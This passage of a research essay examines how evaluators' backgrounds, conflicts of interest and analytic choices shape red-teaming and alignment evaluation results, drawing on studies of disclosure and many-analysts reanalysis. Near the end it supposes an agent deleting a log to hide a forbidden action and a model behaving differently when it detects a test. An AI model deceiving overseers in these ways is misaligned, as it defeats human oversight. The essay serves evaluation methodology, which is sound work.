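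Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the type of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. Starting from a success rate of 17%, the first factor would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%. So a developer that reports a lower success rate than its rival may have a safer model, or may only have asked its testers to look for something harder to find.

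They also conclude that designers largely choose the risks an exercise covers rather than discover them. This is plausible, but their simulation measured how often attempts succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they exposed. It also involved no people. Human testers may ignore or misread instructions, or stray from the task and find something nobody asked for. When the researchers repeated the simulation with a more advanced model, first as attacker and then as target, the main patterns held, so they aren't specific to one weak attacker.

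A high success rate is also a poor reason to choose a set of instructions. Judging by the figures, a developer could raise its rate by deleting the definition of harm, but it would know less about what the successes meant. In the chatbot case, instructions to "make the chatbot insult believers" would probably produce many insults and no reports of extremism warnings. Adding members of the religion to the team would help only if they felt free to depart from the instructions. Having them write the instructions might help more. A developer could test this by giving the same testers one set written by members and another written by its own staff.

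### Definitions that nobody chose

The people running a red-teaming exercise often haven't decided what counts as harm. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the program that did the scoring. Fifty-three of the 76 reused an existing list of risks.

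The researchers applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models to see how much the choice of scoring method matters. The reported success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them plainly harmless. But the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that a human rater had judged harmful, which are the cases an evaluation is meant to find.

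One evaluator rated the first model as more vulnerable and another rated the second as more vulnerable, but the human rater found little difference between the two models. Some of the disagreement was error, since the second evaluator flagged refusals for mentioning bombs, and some came from different ideas of harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, some evaluators counted the story as harmful and others treated it as a joke.

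The human labels came from one of the researchers, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. Wan and colleagues observe that a rater with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about a country she doesn't know. This is a good reason for a team to have varied knowledge.

Ten of the 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reused existing collections of prompts, usually along with the categories of harm built into them. One chose a collection because earlier papers had used it, which made his results easier to compare. That is sensible, but reuse can also carry a gap in the original collection into many later studies. Another practitioner found that a collection of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same few actions reworded.

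Building a new collection doesn't remove the problem. One team asked people about stigmas and searched the literature, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another practitioner couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. All 22 practitioners had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside the field. Most were academics, so developers' own teams may be more mixed.

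### What an organisation allows a team to find

A team may also know about a harm and have no authority to pursue it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Several described working from lists of banned words. One government project supplied between 4,000 and 5,000 terms, and testers checked whether the system would produce them. On a social media company's team of four, each person monitored a different set of keywords, and their discussions stayed within the list. Four people from different backgrounds could do that job and never raise a harm that wasn't on the list.

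Most interviewees said that testing began only after developers had built the product, when serious findings were expensive to fix. One tester recalled his boss hinting that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another said that managers ordered his team to stop after it showed that outsiders could interfere with a weather-warning system. These are individual recollections, and the managers might give a different account. But the teams in them had already found the failures, so changing their membership would not have helped find them.

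Testers' low status made it harder for them to sustain objections. In one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and in another the whole red team was made up of part-time interns. Ren and colleagues also report that one company gradually moved the testing of pornographic output from men to women, partly because managers thought women were less likely to quit. The change made the red team more diverse on paper, but it gave the women the most unpleasant work without giving them more say over what the company tested or fixed.

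## Disclosing the evaluator's position

Readers of a red-teaming report usually can't tell whether all the testers came from one country, or whether a manager hinted at the result he wanted. Evaluators can disclose such facts in several ways.

| What evaluators disclose | Who receives it | How it could improve an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A positionality statement, in which researchers describe how their background bears on their work | Readers of the paper | Readers allow for a likely slant, and researchers may notice one as they write |
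| Raters' age, gender, country and so on, attached to their ratings | Whoever analyses the data | The analyst measures how groups differ and adjusts for it |
| A rater's own account of why she judged as she did | The analyst and the rater herself | The rater reconsiders, and the analyst learns what lies behind a disagreement |
| Financial and institutional ties | Readers, customers and regulators | They discount the result, and evaluators avoid ties they would rather not disclose |

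Disclosure of raters' positions is easiest for an analyst to use, because the analyst can reweight the ratings. If members of a religion call 60% of borderline replies demeaning and outsiders call 20% demeaning, a panel with one member in ten will give an average of 24%. If members make up 30% of the people who will read such replies, an analyst who knows which ratings came from members can reweight the average to 32%. Reweighting only helps when the recorded groups rate differently, and age, gender and country usually explain little of the variation in safety ratings.

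Readers have to adjust for an evaluator's disclosed position themselves. According to *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, this requires that readers can estimate how far the tie influenced the advice and correct for it, and that the disclosure does no harm of its own that they fail to correct. When an evaluator takes money from a developer, readers can at least guess which way it might bias the evaluation, since the developer would probably like a favourable result. They usually can't guess even the direction of the bias from learning that an evaluator is Canadian or trained as a sociologist.

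### What one statement tells a reader

Rismani and colleagues, who collected the 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems, end their paper with a positionality statement. They write that they are based in the United States and Canada, with expertise ranging from robotics to sociology and experience in both industry and academia. Knowing how people in both settings measure things helped them resolve gaps and inconsistencies in the papers they reviewed. They also acknowledge that their selection and framing of the material were subjective.

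Where a paper was unclear, the team relied partly on its own experience, so a team with different experience might have classified some measures differently. But readers can't tell from the statement which of the 791 entries this affected, or whether it made any of the reported percentages too high or too low.

"Industry" here includes Google. Two of the five authors work at Google Research, and Google funded the project. Both facts are disclosed on the first page and in the acknowledgements, but not in the statement. It's also hard to know how to adjust for them. Rismani and colleagues criticise current measures as fragmented and far removed from the harm that people experience, which isn't an obviously convenient conclusion for a company that builds AI systems. A reader who automatically discounted the criticism because of Google's money might be adjusting in the wrong direction.

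The statement also omits a more specific influence. The team sorted harms into five categories from an earlier paper led by Renee Shelby, who is also an author of this one. They cite that paper and say that other classifications exist, so they aren't hiding the influence. The team also published its full dataset, so a sceptic can sort the measures under another scheme and see which findings change. For checking a particular result, the dataset is much more useful than knowing where the team lives. A red team's published instructions are useful in the same way.

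### Asking raters to explain themselves

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) asked raters to do some of the self-examination that Harding demands of researchers. Thirty crowdworkers first named their ethnicity, gender and ability and noted how each had helped or hurt them in life. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products, chosen to raise questions about gender discrimination. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their reaction, and explained why. The task took between 10 and 67 minutes, with an average of 32. Five workers also gave one-hour interviews.

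The workers' explanations contained information that a demographic form would not have recorded. One black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's reference to a male-dominated executive team, but her ethnicity when she objected to the beauty advertisement. Her demographic details were the same in both cases, so an analyst could not have learned from them which one mattered in each. Some workers also admitted the limits of what they knew. A white man, for example, said he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

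A few also changed their views. One woman called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who spoke perfect English. Reflecting on her identity may have prompted this, but she had also reread the text, which might have been enough on its own. Arzberger and colleagues say the exercise encouraged slower deliberation. That is plausible when people spend half an hour on two short texts, but the researchers had no comparison group and didn't time the same workers on ordinary ratings.

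The explanations weren't always easy to use. One worker criticised the beauty advertisement mainly for excluding people on low incomes, but tagged her comment "gender". Another highlighted the word "exclusive" without making clear whether she approved of it. People can also be wrong about why they reacted, especially after a series of questions that invite them to attribute everything to their identity.

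The exercise was hard on some workers. One man said going back to childhood memories could be "a little bit emotional", and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another worker hesitated to share intimate details until she was sure the recruitment platform wouldn't pass them on. Some wrote almost nothing, for example just the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret these short answers as decisions to hold back rather than misunderstandings, though one word is weak evidence for either.

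It would also be expensive. The workers earned £9 an hour, so at 16 minutes per text, having five raters judge each of the chatbot's 1,000 replies would take about 1,330 hours and cost about £12,000 in wages, although raters would do the introductory exercises only once. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complicated cases. A developer could use it for replies on which raters disagree, plus a small random sample of the others in case all the raters missed the same thing.

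A qualitative study of 30 people and two texts can't show that reflection makes ratings more reliable, and it wasn't designed to. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to three groups. One would rate replies as usual, another would explain each rating without mentioning identity, and the third would do the full exercise. The developer could then compare how well the raters in each group agreed, whether they gave the same ratings a month later, and how many established taunts they caught. If plain explanations worked just as well, raters wouldn't need to answer the personal questions.

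### Does knowing the author help the reader?

No experiment seems to have tested positionality statements in AI evaluations, but some have tested similar disclosures in other fields. In *When research is me-search*, participants read a note by a fictional researcher who studied how people see vegans. The note had two versions, which were almost identical except that the researcher was vegan in only one of them. Participants who viewed the topic favourably trusted the vegan researcher more than the non-vegan one, while those who were hostile to it trusted the vegan less.

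In two online experiments about bisphenol A, an industrial chemical, participants judged a hypothetical scientist who either did or didn't express values. The results tentatively suggest that expressing values makes a scientist less credible, although the effect depended on whether the participant shared the values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values. In a larger experiment, 3,700 people in the United States and 135 journalists rated invented academics with different political views, and found the politically neutral ones most credible. The more strongly an academic's posts leaned left or right, the less participants trusted the academic's research, especially if their own politics leaned the other way.

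These experiments all measured trust, and none shows that readers got better at telling good research from bad. The vegan experiment is discouraging because readers' reactions depended on what they already thought of the topic, whereas learning about a possible bias should make readers look harder for the errors it might cause. An evaluator who expects such reactions has a reason to write a bland statement.

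A better test would give readers some sound evaluations and some with a planted flaw related to the evaluators' background, such as a definition of "demeaning" that leaves out a local taunt. Half the readers would also see a positionality statement. If the statement helped, those readers would find more of the flaws than the other half without rejecting more of the sound evaluations.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

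Researchers have studied financial conflicts of interest more thoroughly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing a conflict can make advice more biased. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, which had 147 student participants, in detail. Some were "estimators", who guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others were "advisors", who could examine the jars closely and suggested a value to an estimator.

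In one condition, advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only one of these two conditions included a note to the estimator, in large type, about how the advisor was paid. The table shows the averages.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
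| Suggestion minus advisor's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

With disclosure, advisors raised their suggestions by another $4.00, but the gap between suggestions and guesses grew by only $2.47. Estimators therefore didn't discount enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their errors grew by about 30%. The increase in errors probably isn't due to chance (p < 0.01), though the increase in the gap could be (p = 0.11).

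The jars were an awkward choice because people tended to underestimate their value. The true average was $18.16, almost exactly the estimators' average guess when the conflict was disclosed. Inflated advice had pushed their guesses up towards the right average, even though individual guesses were further off. Someone who sensibly discounted the advice could therefore end up further from the truth.

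Cain addressed this in another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near their university. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors without a conflict suggested about $204,000, whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 if they did not disclose it and $255,394 if they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed. A later replication also found that disclosure made the advice more biased. It found little or no effect on recipients' estimates, although the combined data from the two experiments still showed that disclosure left recipients financially worse off.

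*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why advisors might behave this way. They may exaggerate strategically because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which is called moral licensing. The evidence for moral licensing is stronger. When researchers tested strategic exaggeration separately, many advisors exaggerated more after disclosure, but a smaller group became more restrained.

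Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. In another experiment, people chose between two dice games, one worth on average more than twice as much as the other. Some advisors got a prize only if the chooser picked the worse game. When these advisors recommended the worse game, 52% of choosers followed the advice if the conflict wasn't disclosed, and 81% did if it was. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that might imply the advisor was corrupt. They were less likely to give in when they could choose in private or take time to think.

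These findings don't apply to every kind of advisor. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisors, whose norms often put clients first. Among people who were only playing the role of advisor, it tended to increase bias in financial advice and reduce it in medical advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are less optimistic about favourable results in general, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying.

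Alignment evaluators might resemble either group. Many take professional pride in finding faults, but their field is young and its norms are less settled than medicine's. A regulator reading a safety report at her desk won't feel much of the pressure the dice players felt. Moral licensing seems a more realistic danger. A developer that has disclosed that it tested its own model may feel freer to judge ambiguous cases in the model's favor. This is a guess, because none of these experiments involved AI evaluators.

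Readers of safety reports will also find it hard to learn from experience how much to discount them. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which describes a similar experiment, distinguishes goods whose quality buyers eventually discover from "credence goods", whose quality they can't judge even afterwards. The estimators in that experiment eventually learned what the jars contained, but someone who reads that a model has no hidden dangerous tendencies may never learn whether that was true unless there is an incident.

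Disclosure worked better when people also received advice from someone with no conflict of interest. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, they then gave less weight to the conflicted advice, but only in nearly perfect conditions, when both pieces of advice arrived together with correct labels and the bias was obvious. So a statement that a developer paid for an evaluation should be most useful when readers can compare the evaluation with an independent one. Disclosure may also discourage conflicts of interest. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when health and safety disclosures do some good, it is usually because the disclosing organisations change their behaviour. A developer that has to publish its payments to evaluators may choose evaluators with fewer ties to it.

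### Objections to positionality statements

Some researchers treat these statements as a formality. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024) reports that statements in that field were often short lists of identities, and that most papers didn't discuss how the authors' positions might have affected the research. One remedy is to connect each disclosure to the work. Arzberger and colleagues, for instance, write that none of them depends on crowd work for a living and that they approach it as academics who can buy workers' time. Readers can at least see why this might matter in a study that asks crowdworkers for painful memories. Better still, researchers could name a decision that their position may have affected and describe the alternative they rejected.

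A more serious objection is that disclosure can hurt people. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) warns that marginalised researchers may be disproportionately harmed by revealing their identities. If the only member of the religion on an evaluation team discloses her faith, colleagues may dismiss her findings as special pleading, and strangers may harass her. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) recommends positionality statements for papers on responsible AI but says they needn't include demographic or other sensitive details. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* likewise encourages researchers to disclose their identities but doesn't require it.

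This is a good answer for researchers, who can describe their training, assumptions and commitments instead. But an article in Inside Higher Ed reports that positionality statements are uncommon in research reports and that the burden of publishing them falls on a few scholars. If disclosure is voluntary and only people with an obvious personal stake do it, readers may assume that everyone else is neutral. Raters also have less freedom to refuse than researchers, because they need the work. Removing their names doesn't fully protect them, since a combination of details such as age, ethnicity, disability and native language may still identify them.

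Critics can also object that a claim is true or false whoever makes it. If an evaluator shows that a chatbot added extremism warnings to 30 of 100 innocent questions about fasting, her religion doesn't affect the count. Defenders can accept this. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* holds that positionality statements provide context rather than confer legitimacy. A statement might lead a reader to check who decided that the questions were innocent, but it can't replace that check. The experiments on trust suggest that many readers won't use it so carefully. Journals could reduce the problem by having reviewers assess the methods and data before seeing the statement.

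Finally, recording identities can reduce people to categories. A developer that labels one rater "member of the religion" may treat whatever she says as the religion's opinion, even on unrelated subjects. Arzberger and colleagues tried to avoid this by letting workers choose which parts of their identity mattered and add new ones. This only partly worked, as the worker who wrote about income but tagged "gender" shows. Early trials also suggested that asking people to define their identities entirely by themselves could overwhelm them. Analysts can limit the damage by reading the explanations as well as counting the tags, but on a large project they will be tempted to skip the reading.

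### Does a model have a position?

A model judge that replaces a human rater may also have a position to disclose, though its makers may claim otherwise. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) propose describing language models as having positionality. They argue that "bias" means deviation from a standard. A law can supply the standard when a system decides who gets a loan, but there is none when a model writes a story or discusses politics. Calling the model biased in those cases suggests that an unbiased version exists. They prefer to ask what perspective the model's output reflects, without claiming that the model is a person or can be held accountable like one.

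They also reject a suggestion by a writer named Neuman that models might offer a view from everywhere because they contain representations of many social identities without inhabiting any. They think a model has a particular position that builds up in layers, from the training text through later tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the application to the conversation itself. At each layer, they distinguish the position of the people who made the model, the behaviour those people intended and the behaviour the model shows.

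The chatbot adds extremism warnings to its answers to questions about fasting, even though its developers may have no hostility to the religion and may have told it to treat all faiths with respect. To look for the cause, an evaluator could change only the standing instructions. If the warnings stopped, the instructions would be at least part of the cause. If they continued, she could look at the training.

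The case against the word "bias" is less convincing for alignment evaluations. A developer that defines "demeaning" in writing has supplied a standard. People can dispute that standard, but they can also measure how far the chatbot departs from it. Talking about a model's "position" could also make a fault sound like a point of view. If the chatbot invents a criminal record for a religious leader, it has made a false statement, and the developer should correct it.

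Murray-Rust and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Conti and Seele that programmers set out their assumptions and political biases, so that users can receive an "AI Positionality Statement". For a model judge, a developer could add something no human rater can offer, by publishing the judge's exact version and instructions along with its ratings of a few hundred borderline replies, and letting outsiders run the judge on their own replies. A religious organisation could then submit the reply "simple people who do what their elders tell them" and see its score.

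## What independent and opposed analysts find in the same data

When a developer publishes its ratings as well as its conclusions, other people can redo the analysis, and their answers can show how much a result depends on who did it. Researchers in other fields test this with many-analysts studies, in which several teams independently use the same data to answer the same question. Any differences between their answers must come from mistakes or from how the teams interpreted the question, defined the variables, handled odd values or chose a statistical model, rather than from chance differences between samples.

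### A hundred studies, five analysts each

Most earlier projects of this kind examined a single dataset, and the organisers may have picked topics on which they expected analysts to disagree. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by drawing a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They gave one claim from each study, with the original data, to at least five analysts. In all, 457 people carried out 504 reanalyses.

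To compare the results, the researchers converted them where possible into Cohen's d. A d of 0.5 means that two groups' averages lie half a standard deviation apart.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 of the original | 34% of reanalyses |
| Effect size within 0.20 of the original | 57% of reanalyses |
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% of reanalyses |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% of reanalyses |
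| Opposite effect | 2% of reanalyses |
| Every analyst reached the original conclusion | 34% of studies |

Analysts agreed much more about whether an effect existed than about how large it was. A difference of 0.05 is small, but 43% of the reanalyses differed from the original result by more than 0.20, nearly half the median original effect (0.43). In alignment evaluation, the size of a result often decides what happens next. If the developer's limit is 5%, analysts need to agree on whether the chatbot demeans believers more often than that, not just that it sometimes does.

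The disagreements were concentrated in some of the studies. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of confirming the original claim, all five analysts would have confirmed it in about 22% of studies (0.74⁵). They did so in 34%, so some claims must have been more robust than others. With ten analysts per study, the share confirmed by all of them would probably have been lower.

Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the differences. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no more likely to match the original result, although few people rated themselves low. Larger samples didn't help either, which makes sense because more data reduces chance error but doesn't settle which model to use. The type of study mattered more. Every analyst confirmed the original conclusion in 47% of experiments but only 27% of observational studies, perhaps because experimenters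 control more of the conditions and leave analysts fewer choices.

The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with an average d of 0.49 against 0.73 in the original reports. Aczel and colleagues can't tell whether the original researchers favoured large effects or the reanalysts favoured small ones. They also admit that some analysts may have stayed close to the published method, which they had seen, while others may have wanted to find something new. Some of the differences may be due to errors.

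Many scientists now preregister their studies by recording the planned analysis before they see the results. This stops them from trying several analyses and reporting the most convenient one. But Aczel and colleagues point out that choosing a method early doesn't make it better than another defensible method, which might give a different answer.

### Do analysts' politics explain the differences?

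Analysts may choose different methods because of their training, their habits or the software they know. To find out whether their values also affect the choice, somebody has to record those values before the analysis begins.

For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 158 researchers in 71 teams whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. They submitted 1,253 statistical models. Most estimates were near zero, but for a one-point increase in immigrants' share of the population, about a tenth implied that support falls by at least seven percentage points, and another tenth implied that it rises by at least five. The organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics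 didn't explain the variation.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same 1,253 models. The earlier analysis compared teams with different politics while holding their statistical methods constant. If politics affects results by influencing which methods people choose, holding methods constant removes that effect. The same would happen in a test of whether evaluators' sympathy for a religion affects the rate of demeaning replies they measure, if the test compared only evaluators who defined "demeaning" the same way.

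Borjas and Breznau found that estimates from pro-immigration teams were 8.5 percentage points higher than those from anti-immigration teams, after adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size. Five decisions about method, such as whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Other participants rated descriptions of each team's methods without seeing the results. On average, they rated the methods of politically moderate teams higher than those of pro- or anti-immigration teams.

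This evidence has weaknesses. The standard error of the 8.5-point gap is 3.1 points, so the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and the groups were defined by different standards. One member with strong anti-immigration views was usually enough to make a team anti-immigration, but a team counted as pro-immigration only if a majority of its members held strong pro-immigration views. Borjas and Breznau call their work exploratory and acknowledge that the original experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias.

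### Four teams in categories of their own

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who had already published on immigration and support for welfare, checked this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026). They reproduced the published numbers but traced the result to what they call a coding error. By their account, the way Borjas and Breznau sorted teams by discipline effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideological explanation. Once Auspurg and Brüderl corrected this, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

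Borjas and Breznau gave each category of team its own baseline so that they could compare teams with similar training. In a category with two pro-immigration teams and one anti-immigration team, for example, the analyst can see whether their estimates differ. When a team is alone in its category, the baseline absorbs its average result, and the team contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology, even though no one deleted its data. According to a blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, this happened to the four teams.

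Auspurg and Brüderl had two further objections. First, the earlier study by Breznau and his colleagues had constructed the outcome and weighted the models differently, and with its approach the effect was also indistinguishable from zero. Second, the link between politics and results was weak until the analysis adjusted for discipline. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* (2026) support the second objection. With no adjustments, the coefficient for a team's average view of immigration was 0.00 (standard error 0.01). The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was about 5 points, and it doubled when they adjusted for discipline alone.

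An adjustment can legitimately reveal a hidden effect. Suppose economists are more likely than sociologists to oppose immigration, but also prefer methods that produce positive estimates. The two tendencies would offset each other in a simple comparison, and the effect of politics would appear only when comparing researchers from the same discipline. Borjas and Breznau argue that training can shape both politics and methods. Their critics reply that they never explain why training should hide the effect, and that when an effect appears only after adjustment, the model is often badly specified.

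The published exchange hasn't settled the matter. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and say their conclusions need no correction. In a supplementary analysis that supports their position, they classified teams only by the lead researcher's discipline, which should leave fewer teams in categories of their own. The gap shrank to 6.8 points but remained significant (standard error 2.8).

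Each side also has a long list of models that seems to support it. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 variations and found a significant effect, by a lenient standard, in 88.2% of them. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found no significant effect in 81. The three exceptions were the original preferred model and two similar ones. Both counts can be accurate, because each side chose which variations to include. Models that share a questionable assumption are not independent of one another, even if there are hundreds of them, and the same is true of raters who share a bias.

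The lenient standard was p < 0.10. In a blog post, *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman criticises the authors for marking such results as significant, and for marking results with p < 0.20 in their reply. Commenters pointed out that economists have long used the 0.10 threshold, though nobody defended 0.20. Gelman doesn't think missing a threshold means a result should count as zero. He would rather the authors acknowledged that their data are noisy. Both points also apply to their critics' finding, since an insignificant effect among 71 teams, only nine of them anti-immigration, can't establish that politics makes no difference.

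In the preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also turned the charge of bias on their critics, observing that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. At least one analyst failed to confirm the original claim in 66% of the studies that Aczel and colleagues examined. Even at that rate, ten failures in a row would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But critics presumably choose studies that already look doubtful, and may not bother to publish a check that finds nothing wrong. The record is a reason to examine Auspurg and Brüderl's choices carefully, but it doesn't change how many teams dropped out of the comparison.

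The case for political bias is therefore much weaker than it looked in January 2026, when *Science Advances* published the peer-reviewed paper. Opponents could expose this weakness because Borjas and Breznau had published their data and code. Openness had already helped them while they were preparing the paper, when they found that the original dataset gave the wrong size for two teams. Breznau, who had helped create the dataset, confirmed the mistake.

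In AI research, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a similar case in which changing one line of evaluation code raised the success rate of attacks on a supposedly strong defence to 100%.

Hostile checking can lead to a constructive exchange. In the same discussion paper series, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Response to de Gendre and Salamanca's Comment*, thank two critics for a careful reanalysis that tested their findings and proposed new methods. This is close to the uptake of criticism that Longino requires of a scientific community, though the critics had reproduced many of the findings, which makes it easier to be gracious.

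### Rivals who agree on a test in advance

Once people have published a claim, they have a reputation to defend. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with conflicting views design a study together before they know the result. They agree on what to measure and what each side predicts, often with a neutral colleague to settle disputes. The immigration study didn't test whether opponents who work together get better answers, so its finding wasn't substantial evidence for this approach, even before the critics replied. An article published by Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes diversity of opinion in universities, described it as "substantial evidence".

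*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 participants from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, largely because they had to argue about definitions and methods at the start. Serious personal conflicts and clear winners were both rare. Most participants kept their original theory but came away with a better idea of when it applied.

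One participant's team found that its results contradicted a rival model partly because of a choice the team had made in its own analysis. Many-analysts studies show that such choices matter, but working with an opponent can help people find the specific choice that divides them.

Participants generally thought the resulting papers were of high quality, but they were judging their own work. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, but nobody who had abandoned an adversarial collaboration replied, so the sample leaves out the most informative failures. The evidence suggests that the method can work for people willing to see it through, but doesn't show how often it would work for rivals who were pushed into it.

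Opposed researchers can agree on a result without settling whether it matters. Psychologists have long argued about whether indirect measures of racial attitudes, which don't simply ask people for their views, can predict discrimination. For *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), researchers from both sides tested 2,114 white Americans. Self-reports explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures explained about 2.5% beyond that. The collaborators accepted these figures but left room for both optimistic and pessimistic views of whether 2.5% matters. Similarly, evaluators could agree that a model misbehaves in 2.5% of runs but disagree about whether to release it.

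In another project, rival researchers used large language models to organise their dispute. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, studied the tendency to overestimate how many faces in a display belong to a minority. The two sides disagreed about whether people overestimate more when that group is also a minority in their own community. The models extracted each side's claims from earlier papers, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers refined these suggestions into two preregistered experiments that varied both the faces and the participants' communities.

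People did overestimate more when the group was also a minority where they lived, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. Mellers and colleagues say they didn't compare their method with ordinary adversarial collaboration or any other way of settling disputes, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed. The experiments might have brought the camps together without it. They also suggest that a model can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That would be harder to accept in a dispute about whether the same model, or one from the same company, is safe.

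### What carries over to alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluators can copy the many-analysts design almost directly. The chatbot's developer could give five outside teams its 1,000 replies and the individual ratings, and ask each team how often the chatbot demeans members of the religion. Answers ranging from 3% to 12% would show that the published 4% depended heavily on the developer's choices. If all five answers fell between 3.5% and 4.5%, the choices left to the analysts would have little effect on the result.

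A developer that can't share its data could run a multiverse analysis, in which one team tries every reasonable combination of choices. Aczel and colleagues recommend this when data are confidential or there are too few analysts. For the chatbot, two of the choices are how to combine ratings and whether mockery of a doctrine counts as demeaning. The results might look like this.

| | Mockery of doctrine doesn't count | Mockery of doctrine counts |
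|---|---|---|
| At least three of five raters object | 4% | 7% |
| Any rater objects | 10% | 15% |

Only one of the four results is below the 5% limit. If the developer had preregistered that combination, nobody could accuse it of picking the rule after seeing the scores, but the pass would still depend on two debatable decisions. A full table lets readers see this, but it leaves out any options the team didn't think of, which independent analysts might.

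Wan and colleagues compared eight automated evaluators on the same red-teaming responses, an approach that resembles a multiverse analysis. The spread in their results shows that the scoring method matters. But because one research team chose all eight evaluators, it doesn't show how widely independent teams would differ if they chose their own.

The percentages from social science don't carry over to alignment evaluations. Many alignment results are simple counts, such as how often an agent used forbidden credentials, and leave analysts less room for choice than a statistical model of immigration and public opinion. Other results may leave more, because analysts who read transcripts to decide whether a model meant to deceive someone have few settled methods to follow. An evaluator could learn which results are fragile by giving analysts data of both kinds.

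Sharing data also comes too late to correct some problems. If nobody asked the chatbot about fasting, the 1,000 replies won't include its extremism warnings, and five teams could agree perfectly without discovering them. To test the choice of definition and prompts, the developer would have to give independent teams the chatbot itself and let each team write its own. Differences between their results would then reflect both what they collected and how they analysed it. To separate the two, the developer would also need the teams to analyse one another's transcripts.

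Adversarial collaboration may suit alignment evaluation better than social science, because evaluators can often run a new test within hours. In the case of the agent that deleted a log file after writing that the disk was full, one evaluator believes the explanation, and another suspects that the agent was hiding a forbidden action recorded in the log. They could agree to run the task 100 times under each of four conditions, with the disk full or nearly empty and the forbidden action present in the log or absent. The first evaluator predicts that deletions will depend on disk space, and the second predicts that they will depend on what the log contains. They should also agree beforehand on what to conclude if both factors affect deletions.

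The test could still fail if the agent recognised that the setup was artificial and behaved differently. The two evaluators would need to agree on how to check for that, and they might both overlook another explanation. The result also would not establish how much risk is acceptable. But the test would replace an argument about one ambiguous transcript with predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

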